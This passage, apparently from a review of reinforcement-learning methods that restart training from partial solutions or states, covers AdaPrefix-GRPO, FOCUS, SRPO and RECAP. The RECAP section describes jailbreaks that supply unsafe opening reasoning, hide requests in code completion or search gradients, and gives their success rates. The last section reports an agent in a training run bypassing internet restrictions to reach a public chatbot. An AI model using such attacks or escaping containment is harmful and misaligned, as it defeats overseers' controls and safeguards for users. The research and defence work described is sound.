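| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2 | 70.1 | 17.2 |

The AIME figures are uncertain by up to 8.5 points either way, so the first column is the strongest evidence. The model trained with AdaPrefix-GRPO also solved about 17% of the problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts.

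Continuing a solution takes fewer tokens than writing a whole one, so AdaPrefix-GRPO went through the data about twice while plain GRPO went through it once. This does not explain the difference, because GRPO was still far behind when Beliaev gave it the same number of updates, which took about twice as much computation. However, the budget excludes the measurements in step 1.

Much of the gain also remained without step 4, as a model that never had its prefixes phased out scored 44.8% on the new problems. Beliaev cautions that targeting a 50% success rate on the last few lines of a solution teaches the model only about those lines, and may be an easier lesson than targeting 50% on the whole problem.

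The method helped smaller models more, adding 22 points on new problems for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 9 for one with 4 billion. The study does not show how much of the gain would remain for the far larger models that leading companies train. The reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, though prefixes from sampled solutions did almost as well, at 46.2%. Beliaev worked alone and has not released the training code, and most comparisons between settings rest on one run each.

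### Choosing states of middling difficulty

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy*, measured difficulty by progress rather than success rate. They attached a small network to a language model. The language model reads a Sudoku or a maze, and the network then repeatedly revises a complete draft answer. Each state consists of the current draft and the network's memory.

FOCUS runs the network from the ordinary start and saves the states along the way. It calculates how much the error shrank over the few revisions after each state, then resumes training from the state whose improvement was closest to a target. If the target is a 10% reduction per revision, 59% of the error should remain after five revisions. A state whose error falls from 10 to 9.5 over those five revisions is too hard for the network at this stage, one whose error falls from 10 to 1 is too easy, and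 one whose error falls from 10 to 6 is about right.

With Qwen3-1.7B, FOCUS solved 64.4% of difficult Sudokus and 91.1% of difficult mazes, starting each from the ordinary start state without help. A version that learned only from final answers solved 7.2% and 86.0%, but it differed from FOCUS in several ways. When Chen and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing states, picking them at random instead, the model solved 61.1% and 87.1%. Most of the improvement on Sudoku therefore came from other parts of the method, including practice from intermediate states, however they are chosen. Each test had 1,000 puzzles and each version had a single training run, so the remaining 3.3 points on Sudoku could be luck, though the 4-point difference on mazes is less likely to be.

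Chen and colleagues also removed the added network and tested whether the language model itself had improved at other tasks. After Sudoku training, the smallest model's accuracy at predicting the output of short programs rose from 50.8% to 55.4%, but the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored slightly lower on average across two maths and two code tests.

FOCUS is less comparable to the other studies because it trains on known correct answers rather than on a reward alone. Its results support practising from states of moderate difficulty but are not evidence about GRPO.

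### Returning to the first wrong step

The studies of prefixes start from correct work. Samanta and colleagues start from the model's own failures, as ε-retrain did when it restarted robots just before a violation. Their method, SRPO, asks the model to write its answer as a series of numbered thoughts and then works as follows:

1. Sample answers until one is wrong.
2. Show the same model its wrong answer and ask which thought contains the first error.
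3. Reset to the text just before that thought and sample four continuations.
4. Compare the four continuations with one another and update only the text after the reset. Four ordinary attempts from the prompt form a second group.

Plain GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, including the correct steps before the error. After a reset, all four continuations share those steps, so any difference in reward must come from what follows.

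Samanta and colleagues explain the benefit by extending Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration algorithm. Let p be the share of visited states in which a different action would clearly improve the result. If the agent could always reset to such a state, one update would need only p² times as many samples as with random resets, and its guaranteed improvement would be 1/(2p) times as large. With p = 0.1, this means a hundredth of the samples and five times the guaranteed improvement. The theorem covers a single update and assumes that the agent never resets to any other kind of state.

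Language models often reset too late, leaving an error in the prefix. In a coding test with OLMo-3-7B, Samanta and colleagues compared the model's choices of reset point with those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the resets came at or before the first error, and the rest came after it. At least one of the four continuations was correct after 28.7% of the early resets and 16.3% of the late ones. Late resets can still succeed because a model can notice and correct a mistake in its text, unlike a car that has passed the point where it could brake in time to avoid a wall.

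The SRPO experiments used OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 400 olympiad problems with about eight attempts per problem for every method and three runs each. In testing, the models started from the prompt alone. SRPO had the best result on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen and six of ten with OLMo. Random resets did about as well as plain GRPO, so where to reset seems to matter more than resetting itself.

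However, the models apparently did not improve at olympiad mathematics, even though they were trained on it. On problems from the same olympiad collection as the training set, the Qwen model scored 26.0% before any training and 25.5% after SRPO. The large improvements were in other subjects. In physics, for example, it scored 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% after SRPO, but the SRPO score varied between runs with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points.

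In the coding test, the model learned two to three times as fast with SRPO as with either alternative and reached a higher final score. Training and testing used the same 383 problems with different checks on the code, so the results don't show how well the model would handle new problems.

### Recovering from flawed openings

A prefix can also steer a model towards harm. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some services let the user supply the first part of it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several models 313 harmful requests, together with the first 200 words of reasoning from a less safe model. One model with 32 billion parameters answered safely 72% of the time on its own, but only 35% of the time with the unsafe opening. Openings from a safer model made weak models answer safely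 more often.

The RECAP training method uses flawed reasoning as a start state. For half of the safety prompts, the model has to continue from about 500 words of it. Harmful requests come with reasoning that favours helping, and harmless requests come with reasoning that favours refusing. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model scores well only if it departs from that reasoning. As with PrefixRL, the update excludes the supplied text.

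Peng and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts, including 3,000 ordinary maths problems. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model. "Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on the same prompts with a variant of GRPO. The first three rows show the percentage of safe answers, and the last shows a helpfulness score.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
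| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Harmful requests with an unsafe opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Harmful requests in disguise | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

Only the test in the second row supplies an opening, so the benefit carries over to ordinary use. Ordinary training made this model refuse more harmless requests. RECAP avoided that and did not lower maths scores. With a 14-billion-parameter model, RECAP and ordinary training both scored 99.0% on plain harmful requests, but RECAP was clearly better when the request was disguised or came with an unsafe opening.

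The openings had to be flawed, because when Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the model ended up less safe than with no openings. This seems to be the reverse of the maths results, where correct prefixes helped. A likely reason is that almost every attempt at very hard maths fails, so a correct prefix brings in some successes. On harmful requests, ordinary training soon reaches a point where almost every attempt succeeds. A safe opening then makes the task even easier, while a flawed one brings back some failures to learn from.

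The final model was less safe when every harmful request in training came with a flawed opening than when only some did, because it had not learned to begin its own reasoning safely. Openings of 700 words worked less well than openings of 500.

The August 2026 revision of the paper tests RECAP against attacks that were not used in training. When the smaller model's entire reasoning was replaced with unsafe text, 98% of its answers were still safe after RECAP, compared with 70% after ordinary training. Repeating the unsafe opening three times, with an instruction to start afresh in between, had little effect. In another experiment, openings from a small Llama model were as useful for training a Qwen model as openings from the Qwen family.

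Other attacks still worked fairly often. One hides a harmful request inside a code-completion task, and its most effective form drew an unsafe answer 21% of the time, compared with 48% after ordinary training. Another uses a model's gradients to search for text that breaks its safeguards, and succeeded 12% of the time. As with the Go defences, a determined attacker might succeed more often than these figures suggest. The models were also small, and another language model judged which answers were safe.

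### Limiting what a model can reach

RECAP can start a model in the middle of a dangerous argument because the result is only text, which the trainer can discard. Many models now use tools during training, for example to run programs. If such a model can reach the internet, resetting its text does not undo what it has done there.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. A month later, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the company's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

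OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new arrangement, in which research models train in sandboxes (computing environments closed off from other systems) with no live internet connection. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These measures restrict where the learner can go, whether or not it has learned what to avoid. A sandbox works like a robot's safe set, except that engineers decide what it contains. The protection fails if the barrier does, and the agent in September got through even though it was already under restrictions. OpenAI now has its strongest models test the containment continually.
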